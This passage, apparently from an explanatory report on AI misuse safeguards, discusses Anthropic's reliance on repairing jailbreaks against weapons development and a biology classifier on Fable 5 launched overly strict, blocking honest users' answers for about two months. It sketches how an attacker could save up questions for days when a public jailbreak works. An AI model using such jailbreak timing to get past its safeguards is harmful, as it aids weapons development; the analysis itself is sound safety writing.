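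| Someone downloads unsafe weights | publish a safer version | every old copy |

Anthropic argues that it can rely partly on repair, even against weapons development, because building a weapon takes weeks or months and dozens of questions to the model. In 2025 it expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a 60-day project could still include 6 to 12 such days, and an attacker could save up questions for them. Repair would still help, because the attacker would have to learn a new method each time and might get worse answers. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little guidance.

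When a harm would be irreversible, a company can launch with safeguards that are too strict and relax them later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier, and says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Honest users went without many of the new model's biology answers for about two months, until the August update allowed most of them.
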